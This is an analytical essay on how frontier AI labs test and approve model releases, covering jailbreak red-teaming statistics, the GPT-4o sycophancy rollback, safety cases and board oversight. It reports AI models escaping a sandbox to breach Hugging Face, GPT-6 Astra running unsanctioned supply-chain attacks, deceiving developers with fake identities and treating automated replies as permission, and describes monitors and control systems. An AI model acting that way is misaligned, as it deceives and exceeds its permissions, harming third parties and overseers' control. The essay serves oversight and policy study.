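Red-team results are most useful when they include both how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so it is much more dangerous than a trick that gets one answer. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. However, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

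AISI got a similar result for cybersecurity when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. After six hours of expert work, it had a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

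Six or seven hours is a serious obstacle for a novice, who lacks AISI's skills, but a small one for a state or a criminal group. Anyone who finds a method can also share it, and the next person then needs hardly any time. This is why OpenAI counts the time it takes to fix a known jailbreak as evidence about its safeguards.

Anthropic has reported many more hours of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype filter system, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so the researchers built a more practical version. In automated tests, that version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration in February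 2025, in which 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

The two results are compatible. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of effort, finding none in 3,000 hours shows only that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. At that upper limit, the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration would produce three or four on average. A product with millions of users can attract far more hours of attacks, so a strong bounty result doesn't mean the safeguard will hold indefinitely.

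In January 2026 Anthropic reported on a newer system that had faced 1,700 hours of red-teaming and about 198,000 attempts. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, and the system refused only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. This low refusal rate gives Anthropic less commercial reason to weaken the system later. The AISI and Anthropic figures aren't directly comparable, since an hour from a specialist who studies a system closely may be worth many hours from a member of the public. A Safeguards Report should therefore include the hours spent, who the testers were, what access they had and which version they attacked.

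### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model's behaviour can also make it unfit for release, even if it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

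OpenAI explained why it launched the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Its automated evaluations had looked good, and people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

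Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the one that had limited sycophancy. The trial had a similar weakness, because users can enjoy flattery that is bad for them. A larger trial of the same kind might simply have produced more favourable results.

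OpenAI then changed its launch process. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as problems that could block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and trial results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users opt in to test a model before its full launch.

This check on behaviour fills a gap in the Preparedness Framework, whose threshold for severe harm is far too high to cover most sycophancy. It also gives weight to testers' concerns about problems that nobody has built a test for yet. But a company can't stop a launch whenever one tester feels uneasy, so somebody has to decide which doubts are serious. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that bad behaviour can now stop the release of even a flagship model.

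### New requirements after the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 revealed a different weakness, because the models did damage before anyone had proposed to release them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, cited the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

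OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale to look for problems. Small runs are a sensible first check, but some behaviour may appear only in a larger one.

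OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal use and frontier training runs. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold because their environments did not yet meet the new security standards.

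OpenAI described its new safety reviews in a post on 18 November. Before a model moves to internal use or to release, reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for its capabilities and access. During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model's alignment, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of this environment.

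According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, staff can later give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment, because a sandbox that blocked this access would also make the model much less useful. Stage reviews therefore move the main safety decision earlier. A lab that waits until the public launch to judge whether a model is trustworthy may already have given it access to the lab's own systems.

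OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This suggests that staff would have had time to intervene. The test is weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI designed the system after learning what had happened in July.

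The September escape was a better test because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. Detection worked, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the system raised it, but the human response was slow and the run continued for more than two hours after that. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes the technical delay, but stopping a run still depends on a person giving the order.

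### What a safety case has to contain

OpenAI also responded to the incident by introducing safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so the case needs a specific claim, an argument for the claim and evidence for each step. "This model is safe" is too broad, but a reviewer can check a claim such as "Staff can use this model for coding, with these permissions and this monitoring, without unacceptable risk". Adding a permission would be a reason to check the claim again.

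In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for future models and explained what they lacked. A full case would add detailed quantitative assessments, plans for safeguards and designs for experiments, and could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, it would support a limit on the probability of catastrophe, although Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Like the phrase "sufficiently minimize", a safety case doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, but it does let reviewers see which step of the argument they disagree with.

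OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September cover part of this. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends cleaning training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, and tracking how often models recognise tests, with set levels at which further progress is blocked. It also recommends that labs attack their own sandboxes, keep records that a model can't alter, and run monitoring that can pause training automatically.

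One recommendation is to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down the plan, and staff would lose a useful warning sign. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and it evaluates this during training and before deployment.

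The outside assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November show what the argument for alignment might look like. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts, Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

- training did not reward such behaviour;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
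- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The last claim supports the two before it, because a test that found no problems or a period of internal use without incidents would be much less reassuring if a model could hide its reasoning. A team of six will work on this at OpenAI for four months, so its conclusions will come too late for some of the models already in use.

Safety cases have failed in industries with much more experience of them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it sets a launch date and then looks for an argument to support it. Independent reviewers help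 only if they can see the evidence against that argument and have time to investigate it.

In September OpenAI still treated full safety cases as an aspiration, but seven weeks later it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. These statements are consistent if OpenAI now requires structured documents that fall short of full safety cases. The established requirement for external release is still the Safeguards Report.

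### Where OpenAI's framework rewrite stands

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework it announced in August. In September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. On 10 November, the latest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page were about Control Room, a cybersecurity model and violence prevention. The 18 November post described the new stage reviews but did not replace the framework. The April 2025 version therefore seems to have still been in force at the end of November 2026.

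OpenAI's framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but doesn't specify the standard for Critical ones. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI instead addressed Astra's safeguards in a post, *Path to Astra*. A post about one model can explain that model's launch, but it is a poor substitute for a standard set before OpenAI knew which model would have to meet it.

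According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed in an essay published on 30 November that labs should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It favoured basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). To pass the first threshold, a lab would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. Labs could use perplexity to compare their models, but it doesn't measure any particular danger, so they would still need separate tests for biology, cybersecurity and behaviour.

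## Who inside a lab makes the decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate weighs the evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and decides whether to release it. At the other labs, a senior executive or an internal council usually decides. Other people may have the power to recommend, review or reverse the decision. An advisory group can't stop a launch if its advice isn't binding, even if it reads every test result. A board that can reverse any decision will be too late to prevent a launch if it hears about it only afterwards.

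| Lab | Recommends | Decides | Reviews | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board; the committee can also halt a release |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly with the CEO under the policy's second version | The board; the second version also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a view of decisions | The board |
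| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An "appropriate corporate governance body" | Internal safety councils | No body named |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Senior managers | No body named | No body named |
| xAI | No body named | No body named | No body named | No body named |

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and chief executive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to the chief executive, along with its reasons and any risks it sees. The chief executive, or a person he designates, then decides whether to launch and accepts whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group. The Preparedness Framework says the group can't "filibuster", so it can't hold up a launch by withholding its advice.

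The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI wants a mix of continuity and fresh views, but leadership could also use the short terms to drop a member who often opposed launches.

The chief executive reports to the board. In September 2024 OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

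The April 2025 framework allows the committee to review decisions and demand reports, and it allows the full board to reverse a decision or order a different course. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) gave the board similar powers, but it also promised the board a monthly report and the relevant documents without its having to ask. It required the Safety Advisory Group's chair to share each case with the board when sending it to the chief executive, and it required the chief executive to consult the board on appointments to the group. None of these four promises appears in the 2025 version, under which the board can still get the information but has to know what to request.

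OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk under EU law. In it, OpenAI commits to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that justification fail. For the launch decision itself, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework.

### What the restructuring agreements added

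In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and agreed not to object in return for a series of commitments from OpenAI.

The most important provision for releases is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework because the committee can act without persuading the full board or showing that a model has crossed a threshold. It could, for example, stop a model that was below High in every category but kept exceeding its permissions.

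The committee belongs to the nonprofit. The memorandum requires a contract that gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. When directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

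Delaware obtained advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor the company every quarter and she would sue if she had to.

The agreements are also meant to separate the committee from the business. Its chair can't sit on the for-profit company's board, although he can attend all the board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had evaluated frontier models for the US government. He joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, so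 his appointment appears to meet the requirement.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back.

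These two requests are the clearest public example of a board committee delaying a release at any of the five labs. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or what changed during them. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI's board reversing a launch decision against the chief executive's wishes. Saachi Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled because it fell short of the bar, but that explanation does not establish whether the advisory group, Altman or the committee stopped it.

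Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources for its job. Its members are part-time, and the report found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Most directors still serve on both boards, and two who joined in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers.

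The contract behind the approval right isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether a launch needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. They also don't know how OpenAI defines "safety and security". If the term covers only severe harm, the committee might have no say over a release like the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Another problem is that labs make many of the important decisions before anybody proposes a launch. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The advocates could not establish whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation after the break-in.

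### The Deployment Safety Board and the GPT-4 trial in India

OpenAI's current committee had a loose predecessor in the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft, then its largest investor. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and they used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

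Microsoft may have bypassed the process for that same model. In late 2022 it tested a new Bing chatbot with users in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays an investigation by *The New Yorker*, says that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 and that Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that the chatbot had behaved erratically with some users in India months before it became famous in February 2023 for declaring its love to a *New York Times* columnist.

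In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said only that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made a stronger claim in 2026, when she testified for Musk's side that the Indian deployment came before the board's review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not consider the model itself a huge risk, but objected because OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that the company's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than xAI's.

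*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Altman did not tell OpenAI's own directors about the test in India either. That winter he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. These episodes contributed to the distrust that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he returned days later.

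### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The other dispute was over whether a model needed the board's review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in sworn testimony for the same trial that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, Futurism's *Under Oath* reports. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing *The New Yorker*, and names Jason Kwon as head of the legal department at the time.

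Some written evidence supports this. Windows Central, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack messages, in which Altman indicated that the legal team saw no need for a review. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed that. So the disagreement is about what the lawyers had advised, and Altman could have misunderstood them rather than lied.

Altman defended his honesty in general terms at the trial. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called Altman a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI and Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo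 needed a review.

In India, a partner with its own copy of the model apparently launched without waiting for the board. With GPT-4 Turbo, executives disagreed about whether the board had to review the model at all. Neither episode shows that the board judged a model badly. A lab could prevent such launches and disputes with a rule that every release needs a signed approval, and with software that won't serve a model to outside users until the approval is on file. Any partner that runs the model on its own servers would need the same software.

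### Anthropic's scaling officer, board and Trust

Unlike anyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the formal power to approve a deployment. Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

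The officer is still part of management. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understood the models well, but he was also a large shareholder and helped lead the research that produced them. This makes the board's oversight more important, since the board can overrule or replace executives, as in any company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep that board from answering only to investors. Its trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, and a special class of shares lets them elect a majority of the directors. The Trust can't cancel a launch itself. If it disagreed with how the company was releasing models, it would have to elect different directors, who could then change the decision or replace the chief executive. That could help stop a pattern of reckless launches, but it would be too slow to stop a particular one. Christiano,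 one of the Trust's first trustees, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release directly.

Anthropic's design also lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The company's stock listing in November 2026 makes this override more important, because new shareholders may hold some of the votes. How strong the Trust is now depends on three terms in the listed company's charter: the size of the supermajority, the classes of shares that count towards it and the trustees' right to elect directors.

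### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework requires an "appropriate corporate governance body" to approve the safety case for a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The February 2025 version gave three examples, all internal, of bodies that might approve the response when a model sets off an alert: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. The framework doesn't specify which one decides on a given launch or what happens if they disagree, so an outsider can't tell whose approval a particular Gemini model received.

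Meta's framework leaves the decision to senior managers after a review by research and product teams. It gives the directors no role, and they would struggle to overrule Mark Zuckerberg anyway because he is chief executive and chairman and controls most of the voting shares.

xAI's framework provides for "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks, but doesn't set out who approves a launch. The company became part of SpaceX in 2026, and Musk runs both. There seems to be no public record of a board or safety committee halting a release at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although such a decision could easily stay secret.

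### What makes a review independent

An internal reviewer can't be fully independent of the company, but some arrangements make it much easier to say no to a release. The most obvious is having someone other than the chief executive appoint the reviewer. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman chooses the advisers who assess his launches, but the nonprofit's board chooses the members of the Safety and Security Committee. Even that formal independence may not be enough, since critics complain that Altman's allies have filled the board since his return, according to Tech Brew, relaying *The New Yorker*.

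Reviewers also depend on what they are given to read. At OpenAI, the evidence passes through the advisory group and company leaders before it reaches the committee, and people can unintentionally leave out doubts at each step. The committee could check the evidence better if it had a few staff of its own to read transcripts and speak directly to the testers and outside evaluators.

The committee also needs the results early enough to act on them. If it gets the final report the night before an announced launch, it can still object, but customers, partners and the press are already waiting. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum time between the final report and the launch. Even a short fixed period, such as ten working days, would allow time for questions, and outsiders could later check whether the company had kept to it.

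The first people to notice a problem are often junior staff, who risk most by raising it. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy lets any employee report a possible breach of its framework, and the company promises to investigate and to correct any breach it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, so a tester can check whether a warning was included in the recommendation. Anthropic has a process for reporting anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a separate one for taking complaints about the officer to the board.

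These routes work only if people trust them. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees accused OpenAI of using non-disparagement agreements to silence people who left, and called for an anonymous channel that would also reach regulators and an independent organisation. Even when staff are protected from retaliation, a lab may not act on their concerns. OpenAI, for example, launched the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

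A written record lets people check later who was right. OpenAI documents the reports its advisory group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. But when OpenAI publishes its reasons for a launch, it doesn't have to say whether the group agreed, so the public might never know if the chief executive overruled it. The inquiry into Altman's dismissal is a discouraging precedent because, according to Tech Brew, it produced no written report.

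### The case for leaving the decision with the chief executive

The best argument for this arrangement is accountability. If one person accepts the remaining risk, everyone knows who to blame for a bad launch, whereas committee members can each assume that someone else checked the difficult part. A chief executive can also order more testing, pay for better safeguards and move staff to fix a problem, while a part-time committee can mostly only ask for these things. Some decisions also can't wait for a meeting, and OpenAI's framework has a fast track for sudden risks, under which the advisory group urgently reviews a report and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

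However, the chief executive also answers for revenue and competitive position, so the same person judges the risk and gains from accepting it. At OpenAI, he also appoints the advisers, and his team briefs the board. Holding a chief executive accountable afterwards does little good if the harm is irreversible, and it depends on the board knowing what happened, which OpenAI's directors often didn't in 2022.

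Requiring a second approval also delays some safe models. Suppose a chief executive and a committee would each approve 20 per cent of unsafe models and hold back 5 per cent of safe ones. If a launch needs both approvals and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of unsafe models get through, but almost 10 per cent of safe ones are delayed. If the committee sees only a summary from the chief executive's staff and repeats the chief executive's mistakes, 20 per cent of unsafe models still get through. The second approval is therefore worth the delay mainly when the committee has its own access to the evidence.

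Speed is also a much stronger reason to let one person stop a model than to let one person launch it. When a model is escaping its sandbox, minutes matter, so it makes sense to let one person shut it down. A launch can usually wait a few days for a second person's approval. A lab could allow the chief executive, the head of safety or the board's committee to stop a release alone, but require both the chief executive and the committee to agree before it starts or resumes. OpenAI may already be close to this, depending on what the unpublished contract with its committee requires.

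## The choices between full release and no release

The people who approve a launch usually have options between full release and no release. They can release the model in stages, block some of its capabilities, delay it, or withdraw it later. The best choice depends partly on why testing is unfinished. Testers may have run out of time, tested a version that customers won't get, or failed to settle whether the model has crossed a threshold, or an adequate test may not exist.

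### What each option can fix

| Option | Gaps in testing it helps with | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full release with monitoring | No adequate test exists, because real use reveals problems that nobody thought to test for | Harm may happen before staff notice, and monitoring takes a lot of computing power |
| Staged release | Too little time, because testers can keep working while few people have access; also an unsettled threshold | Most customers have to wait, and vetting favours large organisations |
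| Release with some capabilities blocked | An unsettled threshold in one subject, such as biology | Filters also stop legitimate work, and some people will get around them |
| Delay | Too little time, or tests of the wrong version | The lab loses revenue, and users get the benefits later |
| Cancellation | No adequate test exists and the possible harm is severe | The lab loses some of the work it put into the model |
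| Withdrawal after launch | Tests of the wrong version, or no adequate test, because withdrawal limits how long a missed fault lasts | Withdrawal can't undo harm, and customers lose a model they rely on |

Cancellation also makes sense when testing is finished and the model has failed, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

A staged release is useful only if the lab learns something at each stage before it moves to the next. If a lab sees no failures in the first 10,000 uses, the 3/*n* bound still allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. The lab should therefore be prepared for up to 30 failures if the next stage covers 100,000 uses, and up to 3,000 if it covers 10 million. These figures assume that early users resemble later ones. A vetted group contains few people who want to build weapons, so a first stage without failures is weak evidence about misuse.

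Blocking a capability works best when the danger comes from requests that a filter can recognise. It doesn't help much with a model that exceeds its permissions while doing ordinary office work, because there is no subject to block. In that case, the lab has to limit what the model can access or watch what it does.

A model is easiest to withdraw when it runs on the lab's own servers. OpenAI could start removing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within three days because it controlled every copy, but a lab that has published a model's weights can't recall them. Withdrawing a flagship model is more disruptive than reversing an update, since customers may have no earlier version that does the same work. Anthropic nevertheless suspended Claude Fable 5 after launching it in June 2026.

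### GPT-6 Astra by date

OpenAI combined several of these options for GPT-6 Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development, released the general model quickly, and blocked advanced cyber work for most customers.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and on experts' assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

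By 18 August, OpenAI was moving work to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research, and it acknowledged that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known security holes. Because the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious holes that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown holes. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. These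 tests support the rating better than the perfect score does, because Astra could not have memorised holes that nobody had found.

On 3 September, Astra was released to a limited number of organisations, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers to follow within days, the Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported. A stage that lasts a few days can reveal technical faults and obvious misbehaviour, but it is too short to reveal much about rare failures.

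OpenAI released advanced cybersecurity capabilities more slowly. It gave access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for trusted users. Those defenders would be able to confirm that a security hole is real, analyse malicious software and develop ways to detect attacks.

These restrictions also affect ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a request to review it. If the customer is using the API, which lets other software call the model, the task stops. A false alarm could therefore delay a ChatGPT user by a few seconds but end an API customer's job after it had been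 running for hours.

On 28 September, AISI published the results of its pre-release tests. Astra had completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI's instructions restricted the task to a list of local systems, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

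Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it offers no protection if the model accepts an automated reply as approval.

AISI thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, although AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block them. It also suggested that sandboxing and monitoring might be necessary, but warned that both could become less reliable as models improve.

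### Why OpenAI and AISI ranked the models differently

AISI's results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that they could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

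One possible explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on this kind of behaviour in training, but the improvement did not carry over to the situations AISI created. Another is that AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as inclination. If both models had tried to attack in 35 per cent of runs, one that completed five out of six attempts would have succeeded in about 29 per cent of runs, and one that completed fewer than one in five would have succeeded in about 6 per cent. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often in general, so skill is probably only part of the explanation.

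AISI's report came 25 days after the rollout began, so the first customers didn't have its results when they decided whether to use Astra. The day after the report, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. An agent that runs all the time has more opportunities to exceed its permissions than one that answers a single request, so an assessment of this launch should cover the appendix as well as the original card.

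In December AISI published stronger evidence that the Critical rating was right. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports important limits to the test. The network had no security team to respond, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended.

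### Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule

Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Because the rule covers development, it applies even to a model that OpenAI never plans to release.

*Path to Astra* doesn't mention this rule or explain how OpenAI met it. The company claims that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which is the framework's separate requirement for a launch. The post comes closest to a Critical standard when it describes two dangers the safeguards must cover, but it sets no threshold for either. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out attacks on hardened targets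 from start to finish. They must also rapidly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model that could cause significant harm.

Whether OpenAI kept to the rule depends on when the rule took effect. If it took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, the company could reasonably argue that its new safety and security requirements were the Critical standard. It had introduced them by then and had waited for them before restarting its largest training run. The rule requires OpenAI to specify the standard but not to publish it.

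If the rule took effect on 7 August, OpenAI's position is much weaker. The company paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements, and other Astra training and evaluation continued while staff were still defining and introducing those requirements.

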